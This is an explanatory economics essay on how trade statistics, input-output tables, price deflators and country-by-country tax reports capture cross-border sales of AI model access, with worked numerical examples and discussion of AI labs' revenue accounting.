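In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion of its services through Amazon and Google, or 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. These figures come from a confidential draft of its share filing, which Reuters obtained and 龙 summarises in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. In the public filing of October 2026, cloud marketplaces, the online stores where cloud companies offer other firms' software, accounted for 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. Anthropic amended the filing a week later, and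 Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) put the share at more than 40% in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*.

Anthropic books these sales gross because it sets the price and delivers the service, which in its view makes it the principal. It records the partners' cut as a sales and marketing cost. Reuters estimated that the cut came to $351 million in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar of partner sales. By that estimate, booking the sales net would have lowered that year's revenue of $4.6 billion by almost 8%.

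The effect was larger in 2026. Haranas (2026) reports in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, the companies that help sell its services, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half compared with a year earlier. Anthropic spent only $120 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025, so the 2026 fees must have totalled between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. Subtracting them would cut first-half revenue by roughly 17%, from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion.

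The cloud companies may not have received all of this. At 16 cents per dollar, fees on $7.8 billion of sales would have been only about $1.3 billion. Either the cloud companies now take a larger cut, or other partners received much of the money. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each cloud company or what it earns through each, and they want the US securities regulator to ask for both figures.

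Amazon and Google also collect money for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two cloud companies were due to collect 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. Some of these customers have contracts directly with Anthropic, so a compiler who followed the payments instead of the contracts would wrongly name the cloud company as the exporter for their purchases.

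Axios reports that OpenAI books some partner sales net, such as those through Microsoft, but this is second-hand, from the technology news site The Information. Reuters reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The amount is in the billions, based on the 2026 fees, but that does not make the method wrong. McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

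The choice explains only part of the gap between the two labs. In September 2026 Anthropic expected annualised revenue of more than $65 billion and OpenAI more than $40 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower its figure by 6% to 10%. The filing suggests a larger effect, but even a cut of 17% would leave about $54 billion. A fair comparison of the labs requires subtracting the partners' fees from Anthropic's revenue first. Adding either lab's revenue to the cloud companies' requires a check for double counting.

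### A Polish product with an American model inside

A reseller passes on the lab's service more or less unchanged, while a software firm builds it into its own product. The AI can then cross a second border under that product's name.

Suppose a Polish firm sells a German hospital a program that drafts discharge letters. The hospital pays 100. The Polish firm pays 30 to a US lab for API access, and the lab pays 15 for computing. The example assumes that:

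- the computing comes from a US cloud company
- none of the companies buys any other inputs
- the Polish firm deals with the lab directly, without a reseller or a foreign billing entity
- there are no taxes, and all the sales happen in the same year.

| Country | Gross exports | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 100 to Germany | 70 |
| United States | 30 to Poland | 30 (lab 15, cloud company 15) |
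| **Total** | **130** | **100** |

Germany's trade figures show an import of 100 from Poland and nothing from the United States, although 30 of the 100 the hospital pays ends up there. Total exports are 130 because the API access is counted twice, once when the United States exports it to Poland and again as part of the program Poland exports to Germany.

The location of the computing affects both gross exports and how value added is divided among countries. If the cloud company were Irish, gross exports would rise to 145, and value added would be 70 in Poland, 15 in the United States and 15 in Ireland.

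A lab may spend much less than half of its API revenue on answering requests. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research at another $9.7 billion. Together, these exceed the $8.95 billion that Haranas gives for computing and infrastructure, so the two articles seem to define these costs differently. At 15%, the lab in the example would pay 4.5 for computing and keep 25.5. Moving the computing to Ireland would then reduce US value added by 4.5 instead of 15.

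### Supply and use tables

Statisticians cannot follow every invoice to do this sum for a whole economy, so they start from supply and use tables, like those behind the planned US account of AI. For every product, the total in the supply table must equal the total in the use table.

If the software firm were the whole Polish economy, the two tables together would look like this:

| Product | Made in Poland | Imports | Total supply | Bought by the software firm | Exports | Total use |
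|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Model access | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The firm's output is 100 and its inputs are 30, so Polish value added is 70. The balancing rule helps compilers find errors. If trade statistics showed imports of only 10 of model access while the firm reported buying 30, compilers would know at least one source was wrong.

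One country's input-output tables don't show how its imports were produced. The Polish tables show imports of 30 but not the lab's computing bill, which is in the American tables. Researchers therefore link many countries' tables into a single table, in which each row and column is an industry in a particular country. The OECD's inter-country input-output tables and the EU's FIGARO tables are examples.

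### Trade in value added

Trade in value added measures trade by where the income from a product arises instead of by who shipped it. The calculation applies the formula v(I − A)⁻¹f to the linked table.

- **A** is a square table of input shares. Each entry gives how much one industry buys from another for every 1 of its own output.
- **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
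- **(I − A)⁻¹** is the Leontief inverse, after the economist Wassily Leontief. It gives the total output that each industry must produce, directly and through its customers, for every 1 of a product that final buyers purchase.
- **f** is a column listing what final buyers purchase from each industry.
- **v** is a row listing each industry's value added per 1 of output.

The hospital counts as a final buyer if its licence is long enough to be an investment. In the Polish case, A has two nonzero entries. The Polish firm spends 0.3 on the lab for every 1 it sells, and the lab spends 0.5 on computing for every 1 it sells. The columns below are buyers and the rows are suppliers.

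| A | Polish firm | US lab | US cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US lab | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| US cloud company | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, where each power of A adds another round of suppliers. Here A² has a single nonzero entry, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is the computing that the Polish program uses indirectly through the lab's service. The cloud company has no suppliers, so A³ is zero and the sum ends.

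| (I − A)⁻¹ | Polish firm | US lab | US cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish firm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| US lab | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| US cloud company | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |

The hospital buys 100 from the Polish firm and nothing directly from the others, so f is (100, 0, 0). Multiplying the inverse by f gives outputs of 100, 30 and 15. Value added per 1 of output is 0.7 at the Polish firm, 0.5 at the lab and 1 at the cloud company, so v is (0.7, 0.5, 1), and

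v(I − A)⁻¹f = 0.7 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 + 1 × 15 = 70 + 15 + 15 = 100.

The formula gives the world total. To get the American part, an analyst sets the Polish entry in v to zero, which leaves 30.

If the hospital instead uses up the software within the year, it becomes another industry in the table and its patients are the final buyers. Suppose it provides treatment worth 400 and buys only the software. The treatment then contains 300 of German value added, 70 of Polish and 30 of American.

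A reseller does not change the result either. Suppose the Polish firm buys the model through a US cloud company that keeps 6 of the 30. The lab's value added falls to 9 and the reseller's is 6, whichever of them records the full 30 as revenue. Computing adds the other 15, so the American total is still 30.

### Where the tables lose the AI

The matrix works because each of its industries is a single company with known purchases. Published tables group thousands of companies into an industry and assign them all the industry's average input shares.

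Suppose the whole Polish software industry sells 1,000 and pays 50 to US labs, including the 30 from the hospital's supplier. The industry's input share is 5%, so the formula gives 5 of American lab output in the hospital's program instead of 30. The error cancels out over the industry's total sales, but not over its exports if the firms that export most also use the most AI. In that case, the table understates how much American AI reaches other countries through Poland.

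For the United States, some international tables group software publishers with book publishers and broadcasters. These tables treat an AI lab in that group as if it bought some of the inputs that newspapers buy. Because no row covers only AI, even an accurate figure for American value added in Polish software would combine model access with databases, office programs and everything else in the category.

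Trade statistics show what Poland imports and from where, but seldom which Polish industries buy it. Compilers therefore usually assume that imports make up the same share of every buyer's purchases of a product and come from the same mix of countries.

Suppose Polish companies buy 400 of computer services, of which 300 are Polish, 70 Irish and 30 American. All 30 of the American services are the software firm's API access, and it buys no other computer services. Spreading imports in proportion assigns the firm 22.5 of Polish services, 5.25 of Irish and 2.25 of American. The hospital's program then appears to contain 2.25 from the US lab instead of 30, and the other 27.75 is assigned to other Polish companies that may not use the lab.

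Billing through a subsidiary adds to the error. If the lab sold through an Irish subsidiary that acted as an agent, as OpenAI's does, and kept 1 of the 30, the other 29 would belong to the United States. But if Polish statistics list Ireland as the source, the formula applies the average value-added share of Irish computer services. If that share were 60%, the formula would credit Ireland with 18.

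Linked tables can also be several years old, because compilers must collect detailed national tables from many countries and reconcile them. That delay matters little for steel or insurance. But Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about seven times the total for 2025. If the Polish firm spent 2 of every 100 on model access in the year of the table and spends 30 now, the formula still gives 2. An analyst can replace the trade totals with newer ones, but can't tell from them which industries' input shares have changed.

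Companies often do not know what AI their suppliers use, but the formula needs each company to report only its own purchases. The German hospital does not have to know about the lab, as long as the Polish firm reports its payments to the lab. Problems arise when nobody reports a purchase, such as a small translation agency's card payment to a foreign lab, or when the AI in a product has no separate price. If a US company adds a model to an office program and keeps the subscription at 10, Polish imports stay at 10. The country totals are correct, but the table does not show that AI is now part of the product.

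### AI as an intermediate input

Coyle and Poquiz argue that national accountants should treat AI explicitly as an intermediate input, because that would show which industries use it and help explain their productivity. They find that surveys currently group AI purchases with other software. The accounts also largely miss industries' use of AI built into tools such as GitHub, a coding platform, and Microsoft 365. Free services make the links between technology companies and their users even harder to trace.

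Surveys of adoption cannot supply the 0.3 in the Polish matrix. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys, one for 2023 and one from 2024, in which about 20% of companies were using or testing AI. The share was 34% in transport, storage and communication in both surveys, but about 15% in the group that includes farming and manufacturing. A company that pays for one chatbot subscription counts the same in these percentages as one that sends a lab millions of requests a day.

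Their first remedy is to collect administrative or transactions data on the AI services that companies buy, which they say statistical agencies are not doing. This is the most useful of their proposals for following API sales because it would measure spending and could be much more current than a linked table. Payment records would work well for the Polish firm, which pays the lab directly, but badly for a cloud marketplace customer, whose single payment to Amazon may cover storage, databases and tokens. Because almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces, compilers would need itemised invoices as well as bank records.

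Coyle and Poquiz also want Britain and the EU to separate software research and development from purchases of software copies, which official figures now combine. This would make it easier to see how much a country invests in building models, but it would help little with the hospital's program, because the Polish firm's tokens are neither research nor a copy of the software.

A third proposal, from Coyle and Poquiz, is to develop multi-regional input-output tables, the linked tables that the formula needs, along with accounts of capital flows, because the data centres behind AI are spread over many countries. They regard the OECD and FIGARO tables as starting points. Such tables have the right structure for dividing the hospital's 100 among three companies in two countries. But even a more detailed table would spread imports in proportion if nobody knew who bought them, so the purchase data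 have to be collected first.

Even accurate input-output tables would miss some of what AI changes. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Tables from that period would have shown factories buying more engines and making more cotton, but not the new way of organising work. Similarly, the Polish table shows that the firm pays 30 for a model and keeps 70, but not whether the firm used to employ twice as many programmers or whether the hospital's doctors now spend less time on letters.

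Asking the sellers may be the quickest way to get better purchase data. A few labs and cloud companies handle a large part of API sales, and two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If a statistical office could learn the industry and country of those two, it would know where almost a quarter of the company's sales went. The disclosures that Strauss and O'Reilly want would not include these details, because they cover payments to partners, token volumes and computing capacity. A statistical office could request the details in a compulsory survey and keep the answers confidential. The lab's records would still end with the Polish software firm, so compilers would need the linked tables to follow the AI from there to the German hospital.

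## Converting payments into volumes when prices fall or nothing is paid

Linked tables follow payments, and payments change with prices as well as with use. If a company's bill for model access stays at 100 while prices halve, the company gets twice as much for its money. Statisticians separate the two effects with a deflator, a price index that turns spending into a measure of volume:

volume = spending ÷ price index

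Suppose a country's spending on model access rises from 100 to 150 while the price index falls from 1 to 0.75. The volume at first-year prices doubles, from 100 to 200 (150 ÷ 0.75). A statistician who assumed that prices had not changed would report growth of only 50%.

Real GDP, the measure behind most reports of economic growth, depends on the same calculation. For each industry, statisticians usually deflate sales and purchases separately and then subtract purchases from sales, a method called double deflation. If the price index for model access falls too slowly, real GDP still comes out right when a domestic lab sells to a domestic company for its everyday work, because the lab's output and the company's purchases are understated by the same amount. But when a lab sells to a company abroad, growth looks too low in the lab's country and too high in the company's.

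The United States has no deflator specific to AI, according to New Space Economy. Coyle and Poquiz explain that producing one is difficult partly because statistical offices mostly adjust for quality in goods with stable, visible features, such as cars, while an AI service can improve through fine-tuning and user feedback at an unchanged price. Newer models may also generate far more text than older ones to do the same job.

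### Tokens, tasks and capability

The insurer from earlier sections paid $13,500 for a million summaries of customers' letters. Each request used 2,500 tokens, at an average of $5.40 per million tokens. Suppose that a year later the insurer has 1.5 million letters to summarize and uses a newer model. This model costs half as much per token but uses 10,000 tokens per letter because it reasons at length before answering, so the insurer pays $40,500. Suppose also that a small new model could write summaries as good as last year's for a tenth of last year's price.

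The insurer's spending has tripled. The growth in volume depends on the unit.

| Unit | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Volume in year 2 (year 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens | $5.40 | $2.70 | 6 |
| One letter summarised | 1.35 cents | 2.70 cents | 1.5 |
| One summary of year-1 quality | 1.35 cents | 0.135 cents | 30 |

Tokens are the easiest unit to count because sellers already bill by them. But counting tokens treats the extra reasoning as extra output, even if the summaries are no better, and gives equal weight to tokens of very different quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists prices from $0.15 per million tokens for a small OpenAI model to $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus. A customer who moved all its work from the small model to Claude Opus would pay 100 times as much per token, but its token count might not change.

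Counting letters comes closer to measuring what the insurer wants. By this measure the price has doubled, which is misleading if the new summaries catch errors that the old ones missed. A statistical office would also need to know what each customer uses the model for, which the lab's bill doesn't show.

The third unit probably gives too much credit for progress. It treats the insurer's $40,500 as equal to 30 million summaries of last year's quality, although the insurer had only 1.5 million letters. The insurer could have bought the cheaper summaries but chose better ones at 20 times the price, which shows that it valued the improvement, but not that one new summary is worth 20 old ones. A good deflator would give growth somewhere between 1.5 and 30, depending on how much better the new summaries are.

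Some people already measure trade by counting tokens. Sina's *本届服贸会多份重磅报告发布* (2026), a news item about reports launched at a Chinese trade fair, puts worldwide use at about 680 billion tokens a day in early 2026 and 7 trillion a day in July. The July figure seems too low to cover the whole market. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $184 million a day. If usage-based sales were still 80% of that, Anthropic would have had to charge an average of $21 per million tokens even if it had served all 7 trillion itself. Some of the tenfold rise could therefore come from the count covering more of the market in July than it did earlier in the year.

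### How fast AI prices are falling

The research group Epoch AI measures the price of a fixed level of capability by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a decline that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold.

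These figures apply to a customer who needs a certain score and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. A deflator also has to cover other customers, including those who pay for the best model available.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, comes closer to that with 21,024 posted API prices for 3,208 models. The paper compares two kinds of index. A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month and averages the changes. A hedonic index estimates how price varies with quality, here using a capability scale built from benchmark scores:

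log price = α + β × capability + month effect

In this equation, α is a constant and β measures how much price rises with capability. The month effects track the price of a model of fixed capability over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% for the hedonic estimate. Better models account for the whole difference. In logarithms, the average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, while the rise in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The hedonic index therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, and e to the power of −0.51 is 0.60, which is a 40% fall.

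The 40% estimate is less certain than the finding that matched models understate the fall, because other reasonable treatments of the benchmark data give between 29% and 59%. There are signs that some models were trained on questions from six of the benchmarks that link the capability scale. Leaving these benchmarks out barely changes the ranking of the models, but under one treatment it cuts the annual fall from 59% to 32%, because the equation uses the distances between models as well as their order.

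February and September 2025 account for half the total change, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu found no clear trend in the price per completed task. The token counts behind that series come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they cannot show whether models had started using more tokens.

Zhu's index gives little-used models the same weight as popular ones, and uses list prices, which large customers often don't pay. In a small test of 56 models in 2025, weighting by tokens increased the annual fall from 86% to 95%. The 40% figure could therefore be too low for what customers actually bought. An OECD index that Zhu cites fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 58% a year, but it also covers other kinds of AI, such as image models.

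To show roughly how much the choice of index matters, the table applies each index's annual rate to the growth in Anthropic's revenue, which was 12.3 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. None of the indices measures Anthropic's own prices, and the revenue includes subscriptions.

| Deflator | Price change in a year | Volume (a year earlier = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.3 |
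| Matched models | −7% | 13.2 |
| Hedonic index, main estimate | −40% | 20 |
| Hedonic index, range of estimates | −29% to −59% | 17 to 30 |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | −92% | 160 |

Two countries that used different price indices would also record different volumes for the same trade. Suppose the United States sells France 100 worth of model access in both years. If the United States uses the hedonic index and France uses the matched-model index, the volume of US exports grows by 67%, while the volume of French imports of the same service grows by 8%.

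### Repricing a customer's bill

The draft guidance on cloud computing from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommends a simpler method. A compiler takes an unnamed high-volume user's bill from a base period. In each later period, the cloud company reports what it would charge for the same list of services.

The method handles complicated pricing well. Cloud companies charge by the gigabyte, by the hour or by the user. They give discounts for large volumes and advance purchases, and charge more at busy times or in busy locations. A real bill reflects these terms, which a price list often omits. The method also removes the need to find an average price when customers negotiate their own.

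The weakness of this index is that its list of services stays the same. Suppose the base bill is for a billion tokens from an older model, which cost $8,000 after a discount. A year later the lab still charges $8,000 for them, so the index has not moved. But the customer has switched to a small new model that does the same work for $800. The index misses this 90% fall in the customer's costs because it doesn't include the new model's price. Because the number of tokens is fixed, the index would also miss the opposite problem, in which the customer's new model needs four times as many tokens per letter.

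When the lab withdraws the older model, the compiler has to replace it with another. Suppose the replacement costs 20% more and is twice as good. The price index rises by 20% if the compiler treats the two as the same service, but falls by 40% if the compiler adjusts for quality, since 1.2 ÷ 2 is 0.6.

Updating the bill every few months would not be enough. In the three months when Zhu's index moved most, the change came mainly from new entrants, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's small GPT-5 models, while models already on sale contributed almost nothing. A compiler who adds a new model to the list and tracks its price from then on still misses the improvement it brought on arrival. The repriced bill measures discounts well, but it needs a hedonic adjustment whenever customers change models.

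US practice has the same gap. According to Zhu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in its consumer price index. Bureau staff have tested hedonic models for cloud services in the producer price index, but only to explore what the bureau might do in future.

### When a cheaper import looks like productivity

A related error arises when a customer changes supplier. Houseman, Kurz and colleagues studied this error in US factories in *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing* (2010). The share of materials these factories bought from abroad rose from under 17% in 1997 to 25% in 2007, and much of the growth came from low-cost suppliers in China and other developing countries.

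Their example is a chemical that costs $10 an ounce from an American supplier and $6 from a Chinese one. If the Chinese supplier wins 30% of the market, the average price falls from $10 to $8.80, or by 12%. The official index doesn't move. The American producer reports that it still charges $10, the importer reports that it still pays $6, and no one reports the $4 that a factory saves by switching. The size of the error is

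bias = (1 + i) × s × d

where i is the price change that the index does record, s is the share of the market that moves to the cheaper supplier, and d is the discount. Here the bias is 1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Because the official index overstated the price of materials, official figures understated how much material factories used, and the missing imports looked like extra American output. Houseman and colleagues estimate that this raised measured manufacturing productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year and growth in real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Outside the computer industry, the error could explain 20% to 50% of the officially reported growth in real value added. These estimates are simulations because no one had systematic data on the discounts. They estimated the discounts from import records, case studies and business reports, and some of the price gap may reflect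 lower quality.

They left out services, but the same reasoning applies to a company that replaces a domestic contractor with a foreign API. In the earlier example, a company with sales of 200 spent 50 on a domestic translation agency, then switched to a foreign lab's API for 10. GDP at current prices fell from 200 to 190. Suppose the API does exactly the same work, the company has 15 workers, the agency had 5, and no supplier has changed its own prices.

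| At first-year prices | Before | After, in official figures | After, correctly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of translation | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Company's value added | 150 | 190 | 150 |
| Company's value added per worker | 10 | 12.7 | 10 |
| GDP, if the translators stay out of work | 200 | 190 | 150 |
| GDP, if they produce 50 in new jobs | 200 | 240 | 200 |

The official figures understate real imports by 40 and overstate real GDP by the same amount. The company's productivity appears to rise by 27%, although its staff do the same work as before. If the translators find new jobs, productivity across all 20 workers also appears to rise, by 20%, when it has not changed.

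The saving of 40 still raises the company's profit and lets the country buy more with its income. But the gain comes from a cheaper purchase abroad, so an analyst who credited it to more productive domestic workers would be wrong about how AI had affected them.

The bias is small if few companies switch. If a country moves work worth 0.1% of GDP to a foreign API at an 80% discount, the error adds only 0.08 percentage points to that year's growth. The error stops adding to growth once everyone has switched, although the level of real GDP stays too high. The bias is also smaller if the API's translations are worse than the agency's. If they are worth only 20 at the agency's prices, the true discount is 50% and the error is 10 instead of 40. If the agency cut its prices to compete before losing the contract, the price index already includes part of the fall.

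If the lab were domestic, the company's real value added would still look 40 too high, but the lab's would look 40 too low. These errors would cancel out in real GDP and affect only the industry figures.

Foreign API access can cause a second error in the years after the switch. Suppose the company spends 10 on it again the next year, while the quality-adjusted price falls by 40% and the official index by 7%. At the previous year's prices, its imports are 16.7 but are recorded as 10.8, so measured real GDP is too high by about another 6. In the lab's country, measured real GDP is too low, because the same index understates its exports.

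A survey of buyers would help measure the price change when a company switches from a contractor to an API, because the company knows what it paid for translation before and after. In 2010, Houseman and colleagues reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had proposed a price index for business inputs based on such a survey. The index would work for translation, which buyers can price per thousand words, but less well when a company uses the API for something its contractor never did.

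### Free chatbots, downloaded models and copied weights

When people use a foreign model for free, recorded spending is zero, so deflating it with any price index gives a volume of zero. Three kinds of unpaid use leave different traces in the records.

| Use | GDP | Balance of payments | Country-by-country report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot with users abroad | Running costs in the supplier's country; no consumption in the user's | No trade with the user | Running costs, but no revenue |
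| Open-weight model downloaded abroad | Chips and electricity where the model runs | No trade in the model, only in any computing rented abroad | Nothing for the download |
| Weights copied to a foreign subsidiary | Income from the model in the subsidiary's country | Investment income in place of a service | Profit in the subsidiary's country |

Most chatbot use is free. Coyle and Poquiz cite May 2025 figures of 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and about 400 million weekly users. When a student in France uses the free version, France records neither consumption nor an import. If the lab buys 10 of computing to serve free users and earns nothing from them, its value added is 10 lower than without them. If advertisers pay for the service, the accounts show a sale of advertising but still no sale of AI to the student.

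Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, often without paying its developer. Suppose a bank pays a foreign lab 100 for API access, then switches to an open-weight model trained abroad, which it runs on chips rented from a domestic cloud company for 30. The country's imports fall by 100. The bank's value added rises by 70, and the cloud company's rises by 30 if it buys no inputs, so GDP rises by 100. The bank uses as much AI as before, and the model is still foreign, but an analyst looking only at imports would conclude that the bank had stopped using foreign AI.

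If the bank already owns suitable machines, its only new payment may be for electricity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Many customers could therefore replace at least their simpler API calls with models they run themselves. The developer's country may still count the cost of training as investment if the developer expects to benefit from the model, but it records no export, however many people download the model.

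Labs can also copy weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, between their own companies without recording a payment. Suppose headquarters in country C sends a model to a subsidiary in country B, which sells answers worth 100 to local customers and pays a local data centre 60. If headquarters charges nothing for the model, B's GDP is 100, and C receives the subsidiary's profit of 40 as investment income. If headquarters charges 40, B's GDP is 60 and C's is 40. In both cases, national income is 60 in B and 40 in C.

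### Putting a value on free use

Coyle and Poquiz list three ways to value free services. The table applies them to the roughly 384 million ChatGPT users who did not have the standard subscription in May 2025. The assumptions are illustrative, except for OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue, which was $7.5 billion.

| Method | Assumption | Value, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of provision | Free users account for half of OpenAI's cost of revenue | 3.8 |
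| Choice experiment | The average user would give up the chatbot for $5 a month | 23 |
| Paid equivalent | Each user receives the value of a $20 monthly subscription | 92 |

Under the cost-of-provision method, compilers count the lab's spending on free users as household consumption. National accountants already value many public services at cost, so the method fits existing rules. But the measured value falls when computing gets cheaper, even if the answers improve, and compilers would need a quality-adjusted deflator to correct that. Paying customers may also already cover the cost of free use. If so, compilers would have to subtract that cost from paid sales to avoid counting it twice.

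In a choice experiment, researchers ask people whether they would give up a service for a certain sum, and vary the sum to find out what the service is worth to them. Some experiments use real money, which makes the answers more reliable. The result includes the benefit people get beyond the price they pay, which GDP leaves out for everything else. Tap water, for example, is counted in GDP at its price rather than at what a thirsty person would pay for it. The answers depend on the alternatives. A user might want $20 to give up every chatbot but almost nothing to give up one if another free one is available.

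The paid equivalent is the easiest to calculate because the subscription has a published price, but it is the least convincing for ChatGPT. Paid versions usually offer better models and higher limits, and most free users could have subscribed but chose not to, so for them $20 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

Cost of provision is the best of the three methods for trade and GDP, while choice experiments are more informative about how much people benefit. Suppose compilers value a French student's free use of a US lab's model at 10. France adds 10 to consumption and 10 to imports, so its GDP does not change. The United States adds 10 to exports and to GDP. Because the student pays nothing, both countries would also have to record a gift of 10 from the lab to the student to balance the accounts.

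None of the methods works well for open-weight models. Most of their cost is training, which the developer's country may already have counted as investment, and an extra download costs almost nothing. Cloud companies sell access to the same models by the token, which gives a market price, but competition pushes that price towards the cost of computing and leaves little for the weights. The bank that saved 70 by switching would probably have paid something for its model, up to a ceiling of 70 based on its old API bill.

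For weights copied inside a corporate group, the nearest paid equivalent is the royalty an unrelated company would pay, but such prices are scarce. Compilers could instead divide the training cost among subsidiaries in proportion to the tokens each one serves. If training cost 500 and the subsidiary in B served 8% of the tokens over the model's life, its share would be 40. Like any valuation at cost, this would not reflect how well the model sold.

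## Reading country-by-country tax reports

When a lab copies its model to a foreign subsidiary free of charge, trade statistics show no payment, but the subsidiary's profit still appears in the group's country-by-country report. The rules for these reports come from Action 13 of the OECD and G20 project against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). Only tax authorities see the full reports, but the European Union and Australia now make large companies publish shorter versions.

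### What a group reports

A group has to file if its worldwide revenue reached €750 million in the previous year. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices, sets the threshold at $850 million. The parent company must file within 12 months of the end of the year the report covers.

Each country where the group has a company or taxable branch gets one row. The columns below follow the list in the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026).

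| Column | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Unrelated-party revenue | Sales to customers outside the group |
| Related-party revenue | Sales, royalties and interest from other companies in the group |
| Total revenue | The sum of the first two columns |
| Profit or loss before income tax | Profit of all the group's companies in the country |
| Income tax paid | Cash paid during the year, including tax for other years |
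| Income tax accrued | Tax due on this year's profit |
| Stated capital | Money that shareholders put in |
| Accumulated earnings | Past profits that the companies have kept |
| Employees | Headcount, without pay |
| Tangible assets | Buildings, servers and other equipment, but not cash |

A second part of the report names every company in the group and gives its main activities, chosen from a fixed list. The list includes research and development, holding intellectual property, sales, and holding shares. It has no entry for AI or for running data centres.

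Under the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024), a group generally adds up the accounts of its companies in a country without cancelling out the sales between them. Suppose a lab has two subsidiaries in D. One sells model access to customers for 100 and pays the other a royalty of 34. The row for D then shows total revenue of 134.

### The four-country sale in the report

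The four-country sale can appear in the report in two ways, depending on whether the billing entity in D sells the service itself or acts as an agent. For simplicity, suppose that the 60 exactly covers the data centre's costs and that the other two companies' only costs are their payments within the group.

If the billing entity is the seller, it has the only outside customer.

| Country | Unrelated-party revenue | Related-party revenue | Total revenue | Profit |
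|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (data centre) | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C (headquarters) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| D (billing entity) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Sum of rows** | **100** | **160** | **260** | **40** |

The rows add up to 260, the same as world exports under the payment rule, although the customer paid only 100. Country A has no row because the group has no company there. If the group had a sales office in A, A would have a row, but the customer's 100 would still be in D's row.

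Now suppose the billing entity is an agent, which collects the money for headquarters and earns a fee of 5.

| Country | Unrelated-party revenue | Related-party revenue | Total revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (data centre) | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C (headquarters) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 35 |
| D (billing entity) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Sum of rows** | **100** | **65** | **165** | **40** |

An analyst relying on total revenue would think the group had shrunk by 37%. Unrelated-party revenue is a better measure of a group's size because it totals 100 in both versions. But it is a poor guide to where the customers are, because the 100 moves from D to C when the contract changes.

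If the lab rents its computing from an independent firm, as many labs do, the lab's report has no row for B. The rows then add up to 200 in the first version and 105 in the second. The cloud company reports the servers in B instead, combined with everything else it owns there.

### Whether profits are counted twice

Profits should add up correctly across countries, because a payment between two companies in the same group is a cost to one and revenue to the other. But dividends can cause the same profit to be counted more than once. Suppose a subsidiary in D makes a profit of 30 and pays it to a holding company in E, which passes it on to headquarters in C. If the holding company and headquarters both count the dividend as profit, the reported profits total 90 instead of 30.

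The OECD warns that the profits in its statistics may include such dividends, and it links to studies of the problem's size by five countries, including Ireland and the Netherlands. Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026), a method note from a campaign group that estimates tax losses, applies a correction to the earlier years of the data.

Researchers had already debated a similar problem in US survey data. *Double counting accounting* (Blouin and Robinson, 2020) argues that influential estimates of profit shifting are too high because they rest on a misunderstanding of how the US international accounts treat affiliates a parent owns indirectly. If a Dutch holding company owns an Irish business, the Irish profit can appear in the figures for both countries. Groups often put holding companies in low-tax countries, so the extra profit tends to show up there.

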